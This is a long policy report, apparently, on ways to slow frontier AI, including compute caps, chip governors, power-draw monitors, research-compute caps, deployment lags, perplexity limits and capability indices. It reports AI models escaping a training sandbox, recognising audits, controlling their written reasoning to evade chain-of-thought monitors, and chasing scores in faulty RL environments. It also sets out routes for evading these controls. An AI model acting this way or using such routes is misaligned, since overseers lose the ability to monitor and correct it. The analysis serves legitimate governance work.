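1. A meter in each chip counts operations and signs the count with a secret key, so the owner can't alter it without detection.
2. The chip holds a licence for a certain number of operations or a certain period. When the licence runs out, the chip slows down or stops.
3. To renew it, the owner sends the regulator the signed count and a request for more computing. If the total is within the cap, the regulator returns a new licence with its own signature, which the chip checks.
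4. The chip exchanges data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips. The owner can run many small jobs, but can't easily spread one very large job over tens of thousands of chips.

A governor built into a chip to limit its computing power does fairly well on the self-modification test, because even a model that can rewrite its harness can't rewrite the circuits it runs on. The model could still look for flaws in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, or move its work to older chips that have no governor.

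Current data-centre chips can already prove cryptographically which firmware they are running, but expiring licences and limits on linking AI chips are still mostly designs. Aguirre thinks that firmware updates could add many such controls to chips already in use, but that a robust version would need new hardware. Tools for checking what a chip is doing are also immature. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty signed today would probably require countries to shut down data centres and rely on inspectors and satellites until better tools allowed the data centres to restart.

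One promising tool monitors a chip through its power supply, without relying on the chip itself. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clipped a sensor around a chip's power supply and recorded 23.4 hours of current while the chip was idle, training a model or running a model. A program learned the current patterns of the permitted activities, idling and running models, and raised an alarm at anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. When training alternated with permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds.

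The monitor also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one false alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably. An operator could also cheat at the start by secretly training a model while the inspector was recording the permitted work. The monitor could then learn to treat training as normal and raise no alarm.

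### How better methods wear a cap away

Even under a perfectly enforced cap on computing operations, capability could still rise as developers learn to do more with the same number of operations. In December 2025, Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. A model that needs 10²⁸ FLOP today uses ten times the compute that Aguirre's cap allows. At that rate of decline, the same capability would fit under the cap after log 10 / log 6 = 1.29 years, or about 15 months.

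To hold capability constant, the cap would have to fall as fast as efficiency rises:

| Years from now | Cap that holds capability constant | H100s that could reach it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 13,000 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 370 |
| 5 | 1.3 × 10²³ | 10 |

If algorithmic efficiency kept rising sixfold a year, within five years inspectors would have to look for groups of ten chips instead of enormous data centres. MIRI's cap is 1,000 times lower than Aguirre's, but at that rate the difference equals less than four years of progress. If AI doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, efficiency would rise 36-fold a year, and a tenfold margin would last less than eight months.

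A regulator would also have to lower the cap before training methods improved. If it reviewed the cap once a year, it would have to set each year's cap at one-sixth of the computing power needed to reach the ceiling with current methods, or capability would pass the ceiling before the next review. Each cut would outlaw training runs that were legal a year earlier, and the companies that had paid for the chips would oppose it.

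Efficiency gains may slow as the cap falls, because some methods help mostly in large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that is 1.1 times as efficient as the old one at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. Developers would miss most of that gain if the cap were low enough to limit them to small runs. If efficiency at the smaller scale rose threefold a year instead of sixfold, a tenfold margin would last about 25 months. The margin would shrink considerably more slowly, but the cap would still have to keep falling.

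### What Anthropic's disclosure changes

Companies usually keep their training compute secret, so until recently outsiders had to guess how close the leading models were to any proposed cap. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Aguirre's cap would have allowed all of those models with a factor of ten to spare.

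Publishing new training methods is a problem for plans that monitor only large clusters. Plan A, a proposal for an international slowdown from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would make these methods public. This was meant to be safe because inspectors would be watching every cluster big enough to exploit them. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, argues that clusters too small to be monitored may soon be dangerous, or may be already. About 8,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in a year. After two more years of sixfold annual gains in efficiency, 220 could reach the same capability, and those would be much easier to hide.

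The damage depends on which models people are worried about. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that a claim about "most" models allows the largest ones to have used more compute. He guesses that Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could reproduce it with about 10²⁶. Another reply suggests that Plan A could still work, but with a shorter pause. That seems right for any such plan, since secret projects need fewer chips each year, so inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters.

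Anthropic called a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, but since June it has recommended 10²⁵. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the reasoning of Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He thinks the higher threshold would miss some capable models, and that it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, outside the rules. He expects the lower one to bring in more Claude models than rivals' models, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. The change would offset about 15 months of the sixfold trend, so he also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is speeding up research.

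### Compute spent after pretraining

A cap also has to count inference, the computing used to run a model, when it is part of training. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute can go into running the model as it attempts each task, and a regulator who counted only pretraining would miss it. Aguirre's total includes this inference, and backslashN cites McCandlish as confirming that Anthropic's figure does too.

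RL also makes it harder to tell prohibited training from permitted use. The monitor in Kimpson's experiment treated running a model as permitted. A developer might therefore be able to generate the attempts on monitored chips, where this would look like serving customers, and adjust the weights on a smaller hidden cluster. To catch this, an inspector would need to know both what the chips were doing and where the outputs went.

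Running a model for longer can also raise capability without any training. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of 100, then 460 independent attempts give it a 99% chance of at least one success, and a proof checker can pick out the right answer. A cap on computing power for training would not cover this gain, just as it would not have covered the Darwin Gödel Machine's. A cap on computing power for running models might, but only if it counted all the copies working together on a problem. Otherwise a developer could divide the work among thousands of systems, each below the limit.

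### The case for limiting research instead

Caps on training leave developers free to keep looking for better methods. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that this creates a "software overhang", a store of unused methods that could cause a sudden jump in capability when training resumes. Suppose a cap falls sixfold a year to hold capability constant, and governments abandon it after two years. A developer who returns to the original amount of compute would then have methods 36 times as efficient. One training run could deliver gains that would otherwise have arrived over two years, with much less time to test each step.

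A cap fixed at 10²⁷ FLOP would cause less software overhang than a stable ceiling on capability, because developers would use each new method as soon as they had it. But chip makers would keep producing chips, and developers could combine them for a much larger training run once the cap was lifted. A stable ceiling on capability has to hold back both methods and hardware, so capability would jump further if it failed than if a fixed cap did.

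In a comment on Davidmanheim's post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it is crucial to limit AI research and development, because restricting only the models leaves companies accumulating algorithmic progress. He expects that if China stole the resulting methods, the US would probably drop its restraint at once. He also doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume, so he considers it risky to build up a large store of methods in the meantime. He prefers a cap on research compute, followed by a delay before new models may do research.

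Davidmanheim agrees that limits on pretraining alone are insufficient, but would start with a complete stop to training until developers agree on rules. That would keep developers from training the next model, though researchers could still test ideas in small experiments unless the stop covered those too.

### A cap on research compute

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose such a cap in detail. They would limit the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, meaning any work that makes AI more capable, even if it also improves safety. Their illustration compares a company without a cap and one that keeps the share to 20%:

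| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66% | 20% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

A company would log every job on its chips. For a research job, the log would record the owner, the type of chip, the time, the code and data, and any agents that started the job or that the job started. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. About every two weeks, the company would publish the totals, an estimate of the error, and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects not classed as capabilities work, chosen at random with probability proportional to their compute. An outside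 auditor would check the report.

The random sample would be good at exposing large-scale mislabelling. If a tenth of the compute outside the capabilities category was really capabilities work, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including some of it. If only 2% was, the chance would be 45%. The auditor would still have to recognise the work from its description.

Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to get around it. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under that pressure. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, one that reported 20% might be using 26%. They are particularly worried about research on computers outside the company and about capabilities work that staff classify as something else, since both can happen without anyone explicitly lying.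 Nobody has a precise definition of capabilities work. Executives could also deceive the auditor, or a group of employees could deceive the executives.

Anthropic has begun reporting how it allocates its compute. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of this allocation, and the company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside. Disclosing the figures does not cap them, and Anthropic expects them to change if developers agree to slow down together.

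### How much a research cap would slow things down

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% reduces research compute by a factor of 3.3. If labour stayed the same, software progress would slow to 58% of its earlier pace. But Dean and Larsen's cap also covers the compute for AI agents that do capabilities research. If those agents supplied nearly all the labour, labour would shrink along with compute, and progress would slow towards 30% of its earlier pace. The cap would therefore slow progress more as research became more automated.

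Tadepalli also argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will give them more compute for experiments. After accounting for this, he attributes less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI itself, whereas METR guessed 80%. If he is right, restricting research compute would remove one of the main causes of the acceleration.

This cap weakens over time, partly because it limits a share of a growing total. Once a company has 3.3 times as many chips, 20% of them can do as much research as 66% could before. If its supply of chips doubled every year, reaching that point would take about 21 months. Capping research at a fixed amount of compute would avoid this problem, but research's share of the total would then shrink every year.

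Useful research may not need much compute. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett catalogued 36 innovations used in pretraining Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of the time. Half of them would have been possible even if developers had been limited to eight H100s, or to the compute that trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) likewise concludes that restricting hardware may slow algorithmic progress but can't stop all of it.

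This is a serious objection to the claim that a research cap would keep capability fixed. It is weaker evidence about how much a cap would slow progress, because a count of innovations gives small and large savings equal weight. Some of the most valuable methods may also show their benefits only in large experiments, as in Davidson's example. Larsen and Dean (2026), in a companion post also called *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They think this would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to put a more durable agreement in place.

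It is also unclear where the freed compute should go. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, capabilities research gives up 46 points, of which 32 go to customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) instead models moving compute from customers to safety research early on, while capabilities research continues as before. Assuming a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, this reduced the chance to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cut capabilities research. The result depends on extra safety compute producing useful knowledge in time. If safety research is short of ideas or needs to study models that don't exist yet, slowing capabilities would be more valuable than it is in Gan's model.

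### Delaying the use of new models

A deployment lag targets the feedback loop more directly. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines a lag of X months as a rule that a developer may do AI research only with models that are at least X months old, or no more capable than the models it had X months ago. A freeze bars models above a set level of capability from doing AI research. In this report's terms, a lag is a speed limit, while a freeze is a ceiling on the models that do AI research but not on the models that people build with their help.

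Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for internal research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. He compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor. Gould and Bostock tested the idea using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (2026). In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are longer than the waits because slower research at one stage postpones everything after it. The delays are still short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

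How much a lag holds back research depends on how fast models are improving. A model that is 60 days old is about 11% less capable than the newest one if capability doubles every year, and 50% less capable if it doubles every 60 days. A fixed lag therefore slows research most when progress is fastest, which is when people most need time. Research caps take effect sooner, and elifland and romeo rate them about as good as lags or slightly better. Leaving politics aside, they would use both.

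Lags also depend on auditors knowing what a company's chips are doing. Lifland points out that an auditor would have to check that no internal job used a restricted model. A company could also get around a lag by releasing a new model to the public and having an outside customer do research with it, or by using a competitor's new model for its own research. An auditor who couldn't account for all the compute would miss these workarounds.

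### Who gains by lifting the limit

Dean and Larsen's cap is easier for a company to accept than a pause, because the company can use the chips taken from research to serve paying customers. But those chips remain available for research. A developer that abandoned the cap could move them back much faster than it could build a new data centre, and its research effort would jump further if its stock of chips had grown in the meantime.

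The usual argument against a US limit is competition with China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, answers that the US has about nine times as much AI compute, and that this matters more than a lead of a few months in research because, as AI takes over more work, extra compute serves as extra researchers and workers. This argument depends on export controls continuing to work. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, add that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, because the Chinese companies would have weaker models to imitate and fewer methods to steal.

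The second effect requires a limit on research. If US companies stopped only their large training runs, a rival could still steal new methods from their laboratories, and methods nine times as efficient could make up for having a ninth of the compute. At a sixfold efficiency gain per year, researchers would find that much improvement in about 15 months. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to stop and later resume from a worse position. He is more sympathetic to adjusting the speed of development, but thinks nobody has yet worked out what that means in practice, and that policymakers will adopt a flawed design if they don't have a workable one.

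## Limits set by a measure of capability

A cap on compute gets weaker as methods improve, so some people would rather cap capability itself. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* suggested that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast the compute behind new models grows. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, suggested that developers could instead agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, with a new international organisation backing the agreement.

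The rule in the 2023 post would have slowed the growth of capability without capping it, because capability that grows at any fixed rate eventually passes every level. A limit of 10% a year also requires a way to measure capability, and the post suggested tracking only compute and energy. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed measuring capability by how well a model predicts text.

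### Why prediction might measure general ability

Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI's various techniques for particular abilities mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data.

Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can give likely text a short code. A piece of text with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit to store, and one with a probability of 1/8 takes three. A model that assigns a higher probability to real text can therefore store it in less space. Predicting text is linked to general ability because text records the results of many kinds of thinking. To give a high probability to the last line of a correct calculation, a model has to do something like the calculation.

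Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measurement with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives the first three words, and the tester looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". The tester does this for every token in a text the model has not seen, takes the natural logarithm of each probability, and averages:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)

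Here n is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first one, and L is the pretraining loss. Perplexity is e^L, so the loss is also the log-perplexity. A model that gave every token a probability of 1/2 would have a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. A better predictor has a lower loss, so a limit on capability is a level that the loss may not fall below.

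Pachocki published the losses of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code that it kept out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra had a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model 0.732, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic.

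*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the pretraining loss of released models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He doesn't know what they will be, and he thinks developers may not be testing for them. He is extrapolating from a model with a loss of about 0.76, which overfeed.news reports was the one that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. At the recent pace, OpenAI would get from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in about four. At the earlier pace, it would take about 17 months to reach 0.70 and 28 to reach 0.68. If the recent trend continues, there is little time to set a limit that would stop development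 before the loss falls to this range.

Choosing the loss at which to set the limit would involve a lot of guesswork, because a model's loss doesn't show what the model can do. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

### The proposal for common limits

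Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, which developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki asks for an industry standard that sets a first limit and the concrete milestone for going beyond it, with further limits to follow.

His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which are programs that read the reasoning a model writes before it answers and look for signs of misbehaviour. He expects such audits to work less well as the loss falls, and he expects models to get better at recognising when someone is testing or training them.

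Each common limit is therefore a gate, and it would act as a ceiling only until someone built a good enough monitor.

This measure is attractive for self-improving systems because, as Pachocki points out, it would work however much of the development was automated. It also registers better training methods, which a cap on compute misses. If a new method produces a better predictor with the same number of chips, the loss falls. Mowshowitz quotes a METR staff member, posting as Tenobrus, who isn't sure perplexity is the right metric but prefers it to compute alone for this reason.

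Altman and Brockman took up the proposal on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman added, in a statement quoted in Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026), that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases "and as human capabilities grow".

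Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI's post does not give a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty. The post does report that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. OpenAI argues that without shared rules, cautious developers will fall behind.

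In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the post, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if the milestones turn out to be demanding, but nothing in the proposal ensures that they will be. Tying the limit to people also makes it less definite. If "human capabilities" include what people can do with AI assistance, every better assistant would help justify a higher limit. And a loss of 0.75 doesn't indicate how a model compares with a person at any particular job, so a limit relative to people would need some other measure as well.

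### One text, two scores

The losses of models from different companies are not directly comparable, because the formula averages over tokens and each company cuts text into tokens in its own way, using a program called a tokenizer.

Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, with a total loss of 180. One model's tokenizer cuts the text into 200 tokens and the other's cuts it into 250:

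| | Tokens | Loss per token | Characters | Loss per character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 200 | 180 / 200 = 0.90 | 800 | 180 / 800 = 0.225 |
| Model B | 250 | 180 / 250 = 0.72 | 800 | 180 / 800 = 0.225 |

With a limit of 0.80 per token, Model B would be illegal and Model A would be well within the limit, though the two predict equally well. The developer of Model B could also comply again by switching to a tokenizer with longer tokens. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the difference, since the number of characters does not depend on the tokenizer.

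Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any limit. Three OpenAI researchers quickly replied that nobody had proposed a specific rule yet and that adjusting for the difference was not hard. They appear to be right about the adjustment, but Davidmanheim objects to how the proposal was made. He thinks a developer acting in good faith should not leave its competitors to explain why a rule has to change to be fair.

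Measuring per character still leaves open which text to use. Anthropic's first model, Claude 1, had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023. On OpenAI's scale that would be far beyond the 0.68 to 0.70 range, which is implausible for a model of that age. Each company tests on its own code, so readers can compare only the slopes of the two curves, as oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news summary, explains. A common limit would need a common text, which would have to be replaced from time to time and kept secret, because a model that had seen it in training would predict it too well. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could make such a dataset fairly easily.

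The tokenizer may also distort OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If that tokenizer cut the test code into 5% fewer tokens, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would correspond to 0.859 on GPT-4's scale, and some of the flat stretch in the curve would disappear.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the whole curve could be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small. Ord also objects to testing on code, because developers have trained recent models more heavily on it, so the models' loss on code would fall faster than their general ability rose.

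Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, provides some evidence against the second objection. He tested 19 open-weight models on web text, code and a mix of other material, all written after the models' training data ended, and adjusted for their tokenizers. Models that did well on one kind of text mostly did well on the others, and the choice of text made no difference to his main result. He didn't have access to OpenAI's models, so their curve could still be a special case.

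### Gains that the loss does not register

Kaplan replied to Pachocki on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's loss curve. He thinks loss is an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The first is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning (RL).

机器之心 reports the figures he gave for several models. The last column is the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

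| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Losses can be compared among the Claude models and among the OpenAI models. The three Claude models had almost identical losses, yet the last scored 10 points higher than the first. o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with nearly the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to RL. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher.

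Mowshowitz observes that GPT-5.2 differed little in pretraining from GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. If OpenAI had accepted a limit on loss in 2023, set slightly below GPT-4's, it could probably still have made most of its progress up to late 2025, unless the change of tokenizer hid a real improvement.

Ivanov estimated how fast capability rises when the loss stays the same. His models had between 8 billion and a trillion weights and came out between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted an equation that predicts a model's score on the public ECI from two things, the loss of its base model and its release date:

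ECI = constant + b × loss + c × release date

The gain per year at a fixed loss, c, came to 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0), while the best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall. On these figures, a fixed limit on loss would have slowed progress to about 52% of its pace, but not stopped it. Developers would reach a ceiling 20 points above today's best model in about 18 months without the limit and about 35 months with it.

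Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' models. The real effect could well be smaller, because the developers he studied were free to improve both stages of training. If they could not improve pretraining, they would put more people and chips into the other stage.

The gain in ability from a given fall in loss also varies. Between Anthropic's Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7 points. Between Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2, the loss fell three times as much, but the AECI rose by only 2.0 points. According to 机器之心, METR noticed the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's figures, where the rise in its models' ECI scores sped up far less in 2026 than the fall in their loss.

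Larsen and colleagues list four difficulties with using loss as the measure, all of which Pachocki himself acknowledged: loss does not account for advances outside pretraining, it is hard to compare between companies, it is far removed from any practical test of danger, and nobody knows how low it can go. They consider the failure to account for reinforcement learning serious. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training to turn one into an AI researcher better than any human. Such a researcher could probably build more capable systems despite the limit, because the limit would not restrict anything after pretraining.

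### Making a model look worse at prediction

The second drawback Kaplan identifies is that developers could manipulate the measure. A developer close to the limit would want its model's loss to look higher than it needs to be. In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities that matter.

Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, and so assigns it a probability of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so the first Z in the test text makes the model's loss infinite, however capable the model is. An auditor would notice this immediately, but a milder version would be harder to spot. If one token in every thousand got a probability of one in a billion, those tokens would add about 0.02 to the model's average loss, which is roughly how much OpenAI's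 loss fell in a whole year before 2026.

Many of the available tricks are also ordinary engineering choices. Developers usually make smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. According to 机器之心, Kaplan pointed out that changing this schedule could leave the loss higher without weakening the model after RL. Adding a second training objective, or leaving the test text in a format the model isn't used to, could have the same effect. The developer would lose little by doing any of this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss.

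Davidmanheim agrees that a developer could quite easily raise a model's loss on a given dataset deliberately, but he thinks a pretrained model's loss is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives. Larsen and colleagues would rely on competent auditors, who would read the training code and data and could train the model a little further to bring out any ability its developer had hidden. They are less sure what should count as cheating. A company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in missing words, and either would make its next-token loss less informative.

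They still favour a limit, even a flawed one. They think egregious gaming would probably be discovered, and the companies could then amend the standard. They also think slowing down is worthwhile now, whatever happens at 0.68, so the choice of number matters less to them. Their main reservation is that unused methods would accumulate under the limit, as they would under most caps, and they would also restrict pretraining research. Stein-Perlman would rather cap research compute, and considers perplexity a bad measure even for a limit on models.

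### Whether the limit would push developers somewhere worse

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining could make AI more dangerous. Companies would take smaller, cheaper pretrained models and apply much more RL to them. They might even move next-token prediction into the RL stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan's evidence comes from four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. An automated audit scored how often they misbehaved (lower is better). 机器之心 reports that the scores improved with the strength of the pretrained model, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan attributes this to stronger pretrained models generalising better from training meant to make them behave well. RL, by contrast, rewards whatever scores highest. Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments, the simulated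 tasks a model practises on, and a scoring mistake in just one can teach a model to chase scores. Kaplan connects some recently reported incidents with faulty environments.

This is weak evidence for the general claim, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being tested, so it may have behaved well partly because it recognised the audit. The comparison leaves out the most important case, a small pretrained model with far more RL than usual.

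OpenAI worries about the pretrained models themselves. It found that as the loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves less of it visible to a chain-of-thought monitor. Kaplan accepts this and mentions that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor, and he judges that holding back pretraining while RL continues freely is the greater risk.

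If both worries are justified, limiting only one stage would move the danger to the other, so there is good reason to measure a model after both stages.

### How a capability index works

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index for the finished model. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the best known. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of reference notes, explains that the index uses item response theory, a statistical method that puts models and tests on the same scale.

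In its common form, the method assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between the model's capability, C, and the test's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

The slope, s, measures how sharply a test separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 130 should score 27%, one at 140 should score 50%, and one at 150 should score 73%. A computer adjusts C for every model, and D and s for every test, until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

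Not every model has to take every test. If one model takes tests 1 and 2, and another takes tests 2 and 3, test 2 links them. According to the companion notes *Epoch AI*, Anthropic's version of the index, the AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal. Few results link the internal tests to the public ones, however, so an AECI score is not comparable with a score on the public index.

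An index has a clear advantage over loss as a limit because it measures what RL adds. It is probably also harder to push down. Kaplan argues that a developer could lower its index score only by selling a worse product or by lying, and that auditors are more likely to catch a lie. This argument is weaker for a model that the developer never sells. If a company wanted a model only for its own AI research, poor performance at law or foreign languages would lower the model's average score without hurting the company.

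The score also depends on how people run the tests. Anthropic tested Claude with its best internal harness and OpenAI's models with the publicly available one, so GPT-6.2 Astra's 176.4 and Fable 5.2's 179.4 are not strictly comparable. A better harness can raise a model's score without any new training, as the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. A model that scored below the limit in one harness could therefore exceed it in another, perhaps one it had written itself.

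Tests also saturate, meaning that they stop separating strong models once scores get close to the maximum. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%. The index's formula shows the same effect. On the test with a difficulty of 140, a model at 180 should score 98.2% and one at 190 should score 99.3%, a gap too small to measure reliably. Whoever maintains the index therefore has to keep adding harder tests, and each addition can shift the scores of models already on the scale. A limit of, say, 190 would need a fixed set of reference models to keep its meaning. Loss doesn't saturate in the same way, which is one of Pachocki's reasons for preferring it.

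Even a perfect index can measure a model only after it exists. Anthropic's unreleased models scored 175.8 in August 2026, 181.8 in September and 186.3 in November. With a limit of 182, the company would have been just under it in September and more than 4 points over it with the next model. It would have had to delete or lock away a finished model that was better than anything it sold.

A developer can measure loss before RL begins, so it could treat a sharp fall as a sign that the finished model is likely to exceed the limit. But Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet differed by 10 points at the same loss, so the developer would need to allow a wide margin. Kaplan would also track how well models can evade monitoring, how much AI speeds up AI research and how much of that research people still do. Anthropic has published first figures for AI's share of its research and for how well it can oversee its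 agents and step in.

Kaplan wants outside evaluators to work inside the companies, with access much like an employee's, and test the strongest unreleased models. They would be the checker that Altman and Brockman's post left out, but they could only report that a company had passed a limit. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay its next pretraining run by at least six weeks, a decision that did not depend on any score. Landymore reports that Amodei said the delay was meant to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. Anthropic alone will decide whether six weeks was enough.

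## Tripwires that are meant to stop development

A tripwire is meant to settle decisions like Anthropic's delay before they arise. The developer names the test result or event that will make it halt development or add stronger safeguards. The promise requires almost no sacrifice while the threshold is far away, which helps explain why several companies have made one voluntarily.

### What a tripwire needs

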